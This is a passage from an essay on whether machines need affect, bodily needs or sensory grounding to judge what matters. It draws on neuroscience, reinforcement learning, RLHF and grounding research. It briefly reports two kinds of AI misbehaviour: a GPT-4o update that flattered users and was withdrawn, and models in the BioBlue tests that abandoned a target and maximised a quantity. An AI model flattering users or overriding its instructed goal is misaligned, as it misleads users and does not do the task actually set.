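The choice of task has remained a weakness. Decades later, nearly all the evidence for somatic markers still came from this one game, according to *The Psychologist*, which reported that the hypothesis failed when two British researchers tested it in a new setting. A more recent review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, still presents the somatic marker account alongside explanations that rely on ordinary reasoning. It adds that the hypothesis has always allowed a role for reasoning,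 and holds only that emotion comes first and helps explicit knowledge develop.

The "as if" loop makes the hypothesis especially hard to refute. Some people have a nerve disease that prevents their bodies from producing normal sweat and heartbeat responses. If they played the game well, that would seem to prove that the body is unnecessary, but a defender could answer that their brains were simulating the missing responses.

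### From patients to machines

The patients are good evidence that people can reason well about a described problem and still manage their own lives disastrously. Damage to the ventromedial cortex can cause this, and it often dulls emotional responses too. The dulled emotion plausibly contributes to the mismanagement. But the same injury also impairs reversal learning and perhaps motivation, and no experiment has cleanly separated these effects from emotion. The cases therefore support step 2 of the larger argument, that humans rely heavily on affect to tell what matters, but they don't show how heavily. The card game adds little because it presents four options and one goal, so players don't have to discover what is relevant. It also has no bearing on Ransom's argument about context.

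An injury cannot establish step 3, that nothing else can do this work as well. Removing a part shows only what the rest of that particular system relied on. A petrol engine stops without its spark plugs, but a diesel engine runs without them because it ignites its fuel by compression. Similarly, the human brain may need emotional signals because its planning evolved on top of older machinery for hunger, pain and fear. A system with a different history might turn knowledge into action in another way.

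The best reply in defence of step 3 comes from people injured very early in life. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, by Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, describes two adults whose prefrontal damage occurred before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities, but their social behaviour was severely impaired and they were insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions. They had their whole childhood to develop another way of deciding and did not, so the function seems hard to replace, at least in a human brain. However, two people are a small sample, and the rest of their brains was still organised in the human way.

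Injuries elsewhere in the brain suggest that bodily reactions and feelings can occur separately. In Damasio's hypothesis, the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, helps trigger the body's response. Majeed explains in *The New LeDoux* that people with damage to the amygdala can lack the usual bodily defences against a threat and still feel fear. In other people, a threat they are not aware of can trigger these defences without any feeling of fear. A patient's bad decisions therefore do not show whether good decisions require the bodily reactions or the feelings.

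In Damasio's account, a somatic marker can work unconsciously, and through the "as if" loop it can work without any change in the body. A machine would therefore need only a stored link between a type of situation and how well such situations turned out before, which must be retrieved quickly enough to affect the choice. Engineers could try to build that without giving the machine a body. They would still have to make sure that the machine acts on the link, since some of the patients could say which decks were bad and still chose cards from them.

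## Emotion and bodily need as signals of value

A machine that used stored links between situations and outcomes instead of somatic markers would resemble a reinforcement-learning program with a value function, which estimates future reward. Several researchers think that human emotions play a similar role, and that animals' bodily needs determine what counts as a reward.

### How a program learns what a situation is worth

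The value of a state is the expected sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* sets out the standard version, which multiplies each reward by a discount factor g once for every step of delay. If g is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

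The program can't know its future rewards, so it starts with guesses and corrects them after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + a[r + gV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for the state the program has just left, r is the reward it received on leaving, and V(s′) is the estimate for the state it is in now. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the program's earlier estimate and what now seems likely. The learning rate, a, sets how much the program changes its estimate in response.

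Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and nothing before that. It values its position at 0.6, then makes a move that loses its queen and leaves it in a position it values at 0.2. With g at 0.9 and a at 0.1, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.42, so the estimate for the earlier position falls from 0.6 to 0.558. The program learns from the mistake right away, even if the game lasts another forty moves. In later games, positions that tend to lead to the earlier one will lose value too.

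### Sutskever's suggestion

Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks language model training makes too little use of value functions. He explained why in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps to solve a problem, and only the finished solution gets a score. Training then applies that score to every step. With a value function, a model that gave up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn immediately that starting on it was a mistake.

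Sutskever recalled reading about a man, much like Elliot, who lost his emotions through brain damage and took hours to choose his socks. The case suggested to him that emotions modulate the human value function in a way that is "hardcoded by evolution". He gave the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. Nobody scores each turn of the wheel, but the learner can immediately sense how badly they are driving.

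Sutskever also thinks emotions work in so many situations because they are simple. People inherited most of them from earlier mammals, yet still get by with them in a world of offices and cars. Emotions sometimes fail, and his example is hunger (if it counts as an emotion), which guides people badly when food is plentiful.

Patel asked whether a language model might already learn something like this from its training text. Sutskever said that it might, but that this was not obvious. Patel also mentioned DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which suggested that half-finished solutions are hard to judge. A programmer can pursue a wrong idea, go back and still succeed, so a low value partway through could be misleading. Sutskever expected deep learning to overcome this difficulty.

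R1 is evidence that a model can learn to reason well without a value function. DeepSeek had the model write several answers to each question and rewarded each one according to how it compared with the group's average. This takes a lot of computation, because the model has to finish every answer before it can learn from any of them.

More importantly for the larger argument, Sutskever conceded that anything a developer can do with a value function is also possible without one, "just more slowly". On his view, the missing value function supports only the mildest version of step 3, that nothing without affect can tell what matters as quickly or with as few resources. He thought a more basic problem was that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new cases.

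Sutskever also doubted that evolution explains most of this difference. People learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, although their ancestors did neither. He concluded that people may have a better general method of learning. If so, most of the difference might remain even in a model with a good copy of human emotions.

Another difficulty is that a value function produces a single number, which could be the same for fear and anger even though they lead to different actions. A program could store separate numbers for danger and obstruction, but that would go beyond the value functions that reinforcement learning normally uses.

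### LeCun's cost and critic

It is also unclear whether the inborn part of emotion is a value function. In reinforcement learning, designers normally supply the reward, and the program learns the values from it. A newborn's dislike of pain is more like a reward, while an adult's dread of the dentist is more like a learned value. Patel said he was unsure whether to call the brain's built-in drives a reward or a value function.

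In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed separate parts for measuring a machine's immediate discomfort and predicting its future discomfort. Designers build in the first part, the intrinsic cost, and the machine cannot change it. The second part, the critic, learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost.

For example, the designers of a household robot might set a high intrinsic cost for a nearly empty battery and for a violent impact. After a few falls, the critic learns to predict a high cost when the robot is near the top of the stairs, even though the designers set no cost for stairs. The robot also has a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions. Before it moves, it can use this model to compare several routes to the kitchen and choose the one with the lowest total predicted cost.

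LeCun expected such machines to have something like emotions, which would come from the intrinsic cost or from the critic's predictions. The robot's caution near the stairs would be a functional emotion because it would serve some of the same functions as fear.

LeCun and Sutskever therefore agree that a capable machine should judge how things are going before the final result. LeCun also specifies which part is fixed and which is learned. But his paper proposes a plan without testing a working system, and designers still have to work out which costs to build in. If they leave out a cost for frightening the cat, the critic will never learn to predict one.

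### When need changes the value of a cue

The update rule makes a program's values a summary of its past. Animals seem to avoid this weakness by adjusting what they value to the current state of their bodies, which affects what is good for them. Food is more pleasant to a hungry person and warmth to a cold one, an effect psychologists call alliesthesia. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that even seawater becomes a rewarding taste for an animal short of sodium.

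Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested whether such a need could also change the value of a learned signal. They put 12 rats in a chamber where levers slid out of the wall. Whenever one lever appeared, a tube delivered a salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Another lever came before sugar water, and a third came before nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

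After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produce the brain signals of severe sodium shortage. The rats had never been in that state. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They showed no new interest in the lever that predicted nothing. Days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

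The simple update rule can't produce this result, because it changes the lever's value only after the rat tastes the salt, and these rats approached the lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. Suppose a rat values the salt lever at −1, and salt is now worth +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises to −0.8 after the first taste and becomes positive only after the seventh.

Robinson and Berridge propose that the rats remembered that the lever meant saltiness, and that their brains recalculated the value of saltiness. Their formula adds log κ to the stored value, where κ (kappa) represents the animal's current state. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the stored value stays the same. If the stored value is −2 and sodium shortage raises κ to 20, the new value is −2 + 3 = +1, and the lever becomes attractive. The sugar lever did not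 become more attractive, so κ presumably must be specific to salt.

This ability would be useful in the wild. Robinson and Berridge cite a report that elephants in Kenya follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to a mountain where they have eaten salty rock. In earlier experiments, however, rats that needed salt failed to perform an action that had once produced it until they had tasted salt again while in need of it. The sudden change may therefore depend on a distinctive signal that the animal can approach.

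The experiment is good evidence for step 2 of the argument, that bodily states help animals tell what matters. The injection changed which lever was worth approaching without changing anything in the chamber. But the experiment doesn't show that a machine would need a body to do the same. A program could also change its preference at once if it stored what each lever predicts and calculated the value from its current needs, but not if it stored only the final value.

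### Mood and an uncertain sound

Mood also appears to influence value, especially when a signal is unclear. Harding, Paul and Mendl (2004), in *Cognitive bias and affective state*, trained rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to leave it alone when they heard another to avoid a burst of unpleasant noise. The researchers then played tones with pitches in between, which could have meant either.

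Some of the rats lived in unpredictable conditions, which researchers use to produce a mild state resembling depression. According to Brydges (2011), these rats were slower to respond to the food tone and tones close to it, and tended to respond less often. Harding and colleagues interpreted this as pessimism. People in a bad mood likewise tend to interpret ambiguous information negatively. Bristol University's *Rats may be pessimistic too* presented the method as a new way to measure animals' emotional states, since an animal's expectations can be a clue to how it is doing.

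A simple calculation shows why such a bias could be useful. Suppose food is worth 1 to a rat and the noise is worth −1. If the rat thinks an unclear tone has a 60% chance of meaning food, pressing the lever is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so it should press. If it thinks the chance is 40%, pressing is worth −0.2, so it should wait. A rat that has recently had many nasty surprises may have good reason to use the lower figure. Mood would then act as a summary of recent experience that the animal applies to unfamiliar signals.

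Another possible explanation is that the rats wanted food less, which would make pressing less worthwhile even if their estimate of the chances of getting it stayed the same. This would explain why they also responded more slowly to the food tone itself, which was not ambiguous. Either way, the rats' general state affected how they acted on a particular sound.

### Reward as a return to balance

Most theories of reinforcement learning take the reward as given. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out that these theories rarely explain how an animal's need for nutrients makes some things rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the state of the body.

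Their theory starts from homeostasis. Each internal variable, such as temperature or water content, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The animal's drive is the distance between its present state and its set points, and a reward is a fall in that distance:

reward = drive before − drive after

The distance can take several mathematical forms. If the drive is the square of the gap, the same 20 units of water can have very different values:

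| Before the drink | After the drink | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units short | 20 units short | 1,600 − 400 = 1,200 |
| 20 units short | At the set point | 400 − 0 = 400 |
| 5 units short | 15 units too many | 25 − 225 = −200 |

In the program, water is worth more to a simulated animal the thirstier it is, and drinking becomes a punishment when it takes the animal too far past its set point. The program therefore needs no separate rule for when to stop drinking.

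Needs can also compete. With the squared distance, the drives for food and water add up, so thirst doesn't affect the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula, which raises each gap to a power n, adds the results and takes the mth root. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that reduces an animal's hunger gap from 2 to 1 lowers the drive from 4 to 1 if the animal isn't thirsty, for a reward of 3. If the animal also has a thirst gap of 3, the same meal lowers the drive from √97 to √82, for a reward of only about 0.8. Severe thirst therefore makes food less valuable, without a separate rule for ranking the two needs.

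Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided that it discounts the future. Without discounting, a dangerous detour from the set points would not lower the animal's total reward. If its water gap goes from 10 to 30 and back to 10, it loses 800 and then gains 800. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gain is worth only 720, so the detour lowers the total by 80.

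The theory also explains how animals prepare for a need before it arises. In one experiment, animals heard a signal before daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies were compensating for the expected drop. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned the same response, since it kept them closer to their set point. They argue that the theory Robinson and Berridge favour can't explain this, because nothing is yet wrong with the animal's temperature when it notices the signal.

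An animal has to estimate what a drink will do for it before its body has absorbed the water. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it bases this estimate on taste and smell. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck at a key for water in the mouth, but not for water that went into the stomach through a tube. It also explains the appeal of saccharin, which tastes like food but contains no energy.

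Overeating is harder for the theory to explain. Keramati and Gutkin account for it by giving very tasty food an extra reward that is unrelated to need. The simulated animals eat past their set point, as real ones do, but only because of this added term. If this reward can come from outside homeostasis, others may too, such as those for play or curiosity.

A larger limit is that the formula covers only the variables someone has listed. The smell of smoke in an aircraft cabin changes neither a passenger's water level nor her blood sugar. She has to have learned that smoke predicts harm, and she can't safely learn that by experiencing a fire. Keramati and Gutkin show that a simulated animal can learn to avoid extreme states without reaching them, because it usually turns back after a few steps in the wrong direction. That works when danger grows in small steps, but a cabin fire may spread too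 fast for anyone to learn from it in stages.

### Building needs into machines

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) that engineers should build robots that can be harmed. They suggested soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a tear or a strain and would have to look after itself. They thought such a robot would have its own goals, because some events would be good or bad for its continued operation, and that something like feeling might develop from this.

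In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea with a neural network instead of a robot. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. What it perceived and how it classified it raised or lowered its own learning rate, so correct recognition helped it keep learning well. During training, the researchers kept changing which label went with which kind of picture. The vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, especially when the labels changed fastest.

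The result shows that vulnerability doesn't have to make a system worse. However, engineers can adjust a learning rate in response to errors without giving the network anything like a need, so the benefit may have come from the adjustment, with vulnerability as just one way to produce it. Telling digits apart is also very different from finding what matters in an open-ended situation.

The philosopher George Deane (2022) makes a broader case based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensations and tries to reduce its prediction errors. Deane argues that affective feelings are part of an organism's model of itself, and that they "tune" the organism to the goals it has the best chance of achieving in its surroundings. For example, someone who has struggled with a jammed window for ten minutes gets frustrated and tries the door. On a common version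 of the theory, her frustration reflects prediction errors that are not falling as fast as she expected.

Deane concludes that machines will probably need something analogous to this self-modelling to have general intelligence of the level and kind found in animals. A functional state that nobody feels could count as "analogous", so his conclusion is weaker than step 3. A program could record its own rate of progress and switch goals when progress slowed. Comparing the prospects of many different goals, including some it has never tried, would be harder.

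Language models do not reliably stop increasing a quantity once there is enough of it. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave models long tasks in which they had to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with temperature. The models often did well at first, then began to push the quantity as high as possible. They had evidently understood the instructions, since they followed them for a while. Training with a reward that falls as the quantity moves away from the target in either direction might correct this. Some philosophers, however, deny that a need an engineer writes into a program is a real need.

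### Values borrowed from people

Most chatbots already learn from human judgements of what is good. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score. If answers A and B have scores A and B, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is:

1 / (1 + e^−(A − B))

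If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that people choose A. When people choose A more often than that, training widens the gap between the scores. Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

Comparisons between examples can capture preferences that nobody knows how to write down. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person watch pairs of short clips and pick the one that looked more like a backflip. The training needed about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour.

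In one sense, then, a chatbot already has a human sense of value. A person who winces at a cruel reply chooses the other one, and the reward model learns to give cruel replies low scores, so the chatbot can avoid cruelty without wincing itself. Ordinary training text may also contribute, since Sutskever describes it as the whole world "as projected by people onto text". A defender of step 3 could again reply that the value comes from people's affect, but would then be giving up the claim that the machine itself needs affect to use what people chose.

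A reward model usually scores a finished answer, so it provides a reward rather than a running estimate of how a long task is going. Patel asked whether a language model that judges another model's work already counts as a value function, but said Sutskever seemed to have something more fundamental in mind. A reward model's scores also depend on how people react to answers, and what pleases someone immediately may not help them later. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company later said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

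The scores also don't change with need the way the salt lever's value did. A reward model can learn that a frightened person wants a short answer, but only if something in the conversation shows that she is frightened. Unlike the rat, the chatbot has no direct access to the state that determines what is valuable, because that state is in someone else's body. Giving the chatbot needs of its own, such as thirst, would not help it find out what its user needs.

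### Scheutz's dilemma

If engineers succeeded in giving machines affect, those machines might also be able to suffer. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Matthias Scheutz argues that there are moral reasons both for and against building such machines.

The case for building robots with emotions begins with human expectations. Scheutz, a robotics researcher at Tufts University, imagines a robot that helps an elderly woman out of bed. If she shows pain and the robot doesn't react, she may conclude that it doesn't care, because people take a lack of expression as indifference. Designers could program the robot to fake sympathy, but she might then become attached to a machine that can't return her affection, and its makers could exploit that attachment.

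The case against giving a robot genuine affect is that it would have bad states as well as good ones. If it was aware of the bad ones, it could suffer. Scheutz doesn't think a body of metal and silicon rules this out, and he sees no obvious reason why a machine's suffering should matter less than an animal's.

He concludes that building machines with affect is the lesser evil. One reason is that a machine often lacks the time or computing power to find the best action, and a quick evaluation of how good or bad its situation is can lead to one that is good enough. He also expects complex machines to develop some emotion-like states whether or not anyone designs them. An overloaded computer can spend nearly all its time moving data in and out of memory, although no engineer planned this, and guilt might similarly arise when thoughts of a past event keep interrupting everything else.

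Scheutz's most controversial reason is that a robot capable of unrequited love could at least love someone back. He accepts that this would make some robots suffer so that people suffer less. That trade looks worse if the software is easy to copy, since a company could create a million unhappy robots as cheaply as one.

The argument for genuine affect also has weaknesses. Scheutz says that machines will ultimately need affective processes to be sensitive to human emotion, but he accepts that a system can recognise emotions in a face without having any. If a machine can respond kindly and make clear that it feels nothing, designers may be able to avoid much of the harm to people without creating anything that can suffer. Scheutz also expects affect to help with only some tasks, and step 3 requires a stronger claim than that.

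Scheutz suggests that designers might prevent most bad states, much as an operating system can detect an overload and pause some programs. In a machine built on Keramati and Gutkin's theory, designers could keep the deficits small but not remove them, because a machine that always stayed at its set points would have no reward to gain. If reward is calculated from the squared distance to the set point, closing a gap of 2 gives a reward of 4, which is enough for the machine to learn which actions help.

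## Sensation, the body and the meaning of words

A chatbot can tell a hiker how much water to carry, although it has never been thirsty or lifted a bottle. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt that "water" means anything to such a program. They think that words get their meaning from what people see, touch and do, and that a program trained only on text has no such experience to connect them to. Researchers call the connection between words and things grounding. If a machine can't have grounding without a body, sensation as well as emotion supports step 3 of the argument.

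### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The symbol grounding problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. He compared the computer's position to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Every word leads to more Chinese words, and those lead to others. His argument was about programs that follow explicit rules for handling symbols, which were then the standard kind of AI:

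1. Such a program handles symbols only by their shape.
2. Inside the program, each symbol connects only to other symbols.
3. Connections among symbols cannot by themselves make any of them be about something in the world.
4. So whatever meaning the symbols have comes from people.

Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses. The system would store copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors and pick out the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. It could learn the rest of the language from descriptions. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "a striped horse". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad wanted to combine symbols with neural networks because networks could link names to objects but could not build complex expressions from simple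 ones.

Harnad returned to the problem in *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a dialogue with GPT-4. He distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and action, from indirect grounding, through words. He also distinguishes two versions of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. One requires a machine to converse just as a person does. The other also requires it to interact with the things it talks about as a person does, so the machine must be a robot.

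The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their story, two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself.

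Bender and Koller argue that a language model cannot learn meaning if it learns only from the form of language, that is, from strings of words, as they say language models do. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that nobody could work out this relation from form alone.

They also predicted that if a bear attacked one of the castaways and she asked how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus would be no help, because it had never come across bears or sticks. This prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, including how to build a coconut catapult. They therefore retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch, though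 the octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing to it.

That version is easier to defend, but it gives less support to step 3. An octopus that always gave the castaway the right advice about the bear could tell what matters without any grounding, regardless of what its messages meant to it. A lack of grounding supports step 3 only if it causes some mistakes.

### Traces of the world in text

Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are philosophers, reject the third premise. They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding.

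| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding connects words to things in the world, since the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. This counts against Harnad's own solution, because a stored picture of a dog is another representation, and something still has to make it a picture of a dog.

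Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things, and set two conditions for referential grounding. First, an internal state must carry information about a thing through some chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, the system must have acquired, by evolution or learning, the function of representing that thing correctly. Smoke has no such function, so it never misrepresents fire, but a nerve cell that evolved to detect edges misrepresents what is there when it fires without an edge present.

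The philosophers think language models can meet the condition about information because people write about a world they have seen and handled. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it through a chain of testimony that goes back to someone who has. A language model would be one more link in that chain.

Experiments show that text does preserve some of the world's structure. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes that screens use for them, then asked for the codes of other colours, and it did well. They also drew small grids out of text characters and taught the model a few direction words. It could apply these words even when they rotated the grid, so it was not just repeating familiar phrases. Researchers trained another model only on written lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it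 had formed an internal representation of the board.

Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a matching structure is not enough for reference. The distances between six towns might happen to match the differences in taste between six wines, but that wouldn't make a road map a guide to the wines. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for the other condition in training with human feedback. Developers often tell the people who compare a model's answers to prefer truthful ones. Training then rewards the model for matching the facts, which gives it the function of stating them correctly.

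Training on human preferences is the weakest part of Coelho Mollo and Millière's case. People comparing answers reward the ones they believe or like, which may not be true, as the GPT-4o update that flattered users shows. In reply to a related worry, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system can have the job of tracking something and still do it badly, as prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. But the doubt here is whether the model's job is to track the truth or to produce answers that people believe or like. A reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program the model wrote runs, would make a better example.

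Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that a language model's internal states can be about the world, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They do not claim that language models understand anything.

### The world of a tick

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave the body a larger role. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he described how a female tick, which has no eyes, waits on a twig for a mammal to pass. When she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way through the hair to a bare patch of skin, bores in and drinks.

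Von Uexküll called the world that an animal can sense and act on its *Umwelt*. A tick's *Umwelt* contains little more than a smell, warmth and the feel of hair. The tick never has to work out which of the thousands of facts about a forest are relevant, because its senses leave out nearly all of them. It does better than Dennett's robots in this respect, but the selection is rigid. According to von Uexküll, a tick will drink any liquid of the right temperature.

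The tick example shows that an animal's body can determine what it notices, but a creature may still understand things its body can't sense. Von Uexküll worked out what butyric acid does for a tick without having a tick's sense of smell. People have also used instruments to learn a great deal about ultraviolet light and magnetic fields.

Someone who thinks meaning depends on having a body can answer that the scientists already had eyes to read their instruments. As in Harnad's zebra example, indirect knowledge needs something direct to build on. Unlike a chatbot, the tick also has needs, such as blood, but whether meaning depends on having needs is a separate question from whether it depends on the senses.

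A missing sense may affect what people notice much more than what they understand. A passenger who has lost her sense of smell won't smell smoke in the cabin, but she will know how serious it is as soon as someone mentions it. She could once smell smoke, though, so people who have never had one of the senses provide a better test.

### What blind people know about colour

John Locke and other empiricist philosophers thought that someone born blind might learn facts about colour but could not understand it. Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University has tested this idea.

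In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and to rank them by size. The blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour. But sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words, so if blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. They seemed instead to reason from an animal's kind and habitat. For example, they thought bats had the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

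*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), by Kim, Bedny and colleagues, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign's colour serves its function, while buyers choose the colour of a car.

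So Locke seems to have had it the wrong way round. The blind participants lacked some of the facts, but they understood as sighted people do why things have the colours they do. They had evidently learned this from conversation, without any experience of colour. This is strong evidence that people can understand what a sense detects without having that sense, at least well enough to make inferences and give explanations, though it doesn't show that they can know what red looks like.

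The comparison with language models is limited because blind people can hear, touch and move, and they may use these abilities to make sense of what others say about colour. A text-only model has no senses to help it do this. Its knowledge also differs from theirs, because the colour of a banana is the sort of fact it can learn from text.

### What language models know about sensation

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings people had given in earlier studies. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. People had rated, for example, how pleasant or arousing a word was, how much they experienced the thing by smell, and how much they used their legs or torso for it. The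 models received nearly the same instructions. At first they generated replies that they had no body, so the researchers asked how human beings experience each word.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for valence (how good or bad something is), 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. The last two were among its stronger results for the senses and movement. The valence result is striking because one might expect such judgements to depend on having feelings. Even PaLM, the weakest of the four models, reached 0.78 on valence.

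The researchers also checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as closely as two people agree with each other. The table shows the number of rating scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, imagery and similar (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
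| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the sensory scales was interoception, or sensation inside the body. GPT-4's agreement with people on this scale was only 0.11 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other. The other three models did poorly, at between 1.8 and 4.1 standard deviations below. A program without a body can evidently learn which words go with these sensations, though most of the models tested did not learn this well.

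Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about which parts of the body they use, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. More descriptions would help if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

Training on images seemed to help. The more closely a scale was related to vision in people's ratings, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relation accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement between scales. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for only 26%. Scales such as touch benefited too, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not made public, so training on images may not explain all of the improvement.

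Raja Marjieh and colleagues found more favourable results for text in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024). They asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other stimuli were, using only written descriptions such as a colour's numerical code. The answers correlated with people's judgements in all six areas. The answers also reproduced the colour wheel, in which violet sits next to red even though the two are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, so the models had picked up a fact about human vision rather than about light. Learning from images gave GPT-4 no particular advantage on colour in this study.

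The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Artists, musicians and scientists have written at length about how colours and notes relate to each other, but hardly anyone writes about how much a person uses their torso when dancing. A model can therefore learn a lot about the structure of a sense and much less about the part that sense plays in ordinary activities.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste, emotion and morality. The best model's average correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better.

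The result was very different when nobody told the models what to look for. In another experiment, they received 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and listed four things they associated with each. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement (for "art", this might be a colourful painting), emotions and other internal states (a feeling of awe), social life (a favourite concert), and associations between words (creativity). They then checked whether each noun tended to prompt the same types of answer in the models as in people. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models were not reliably better.

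Part of this gap may come from the design. People responded to German words and the models to English translations, and much of chatbots' training is in giving tidy, definition-like answers. But Chlapanis and colleagues found nearly the same gap in a second experiment with different words and a different sorting scheme, at 0.33 compared with 0.91. The models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

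This matters for situated understanding because a model in a real situation is rarely given a list of scales to rate. A model that can rate how emotional a word is, but doesn't bring up emotion unprompted, may also fail to account for it when a customer mentions a funeral in passing. However, the experiment used single words, and a sentence about a funeral is a much stronger cue to emotion than the word "justice".

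The information does seem to be inside the models. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two small Gemma models from Google and found internal features that rose and fell with people's ratings of words, including sensory ratings. Some of these features matched people's ratings better than the models' own answers did. Qiu (2025) likewise reports that models can form human-like representations of concepts from language prediction alone, and that these representations align closely with patterns of brain activity.

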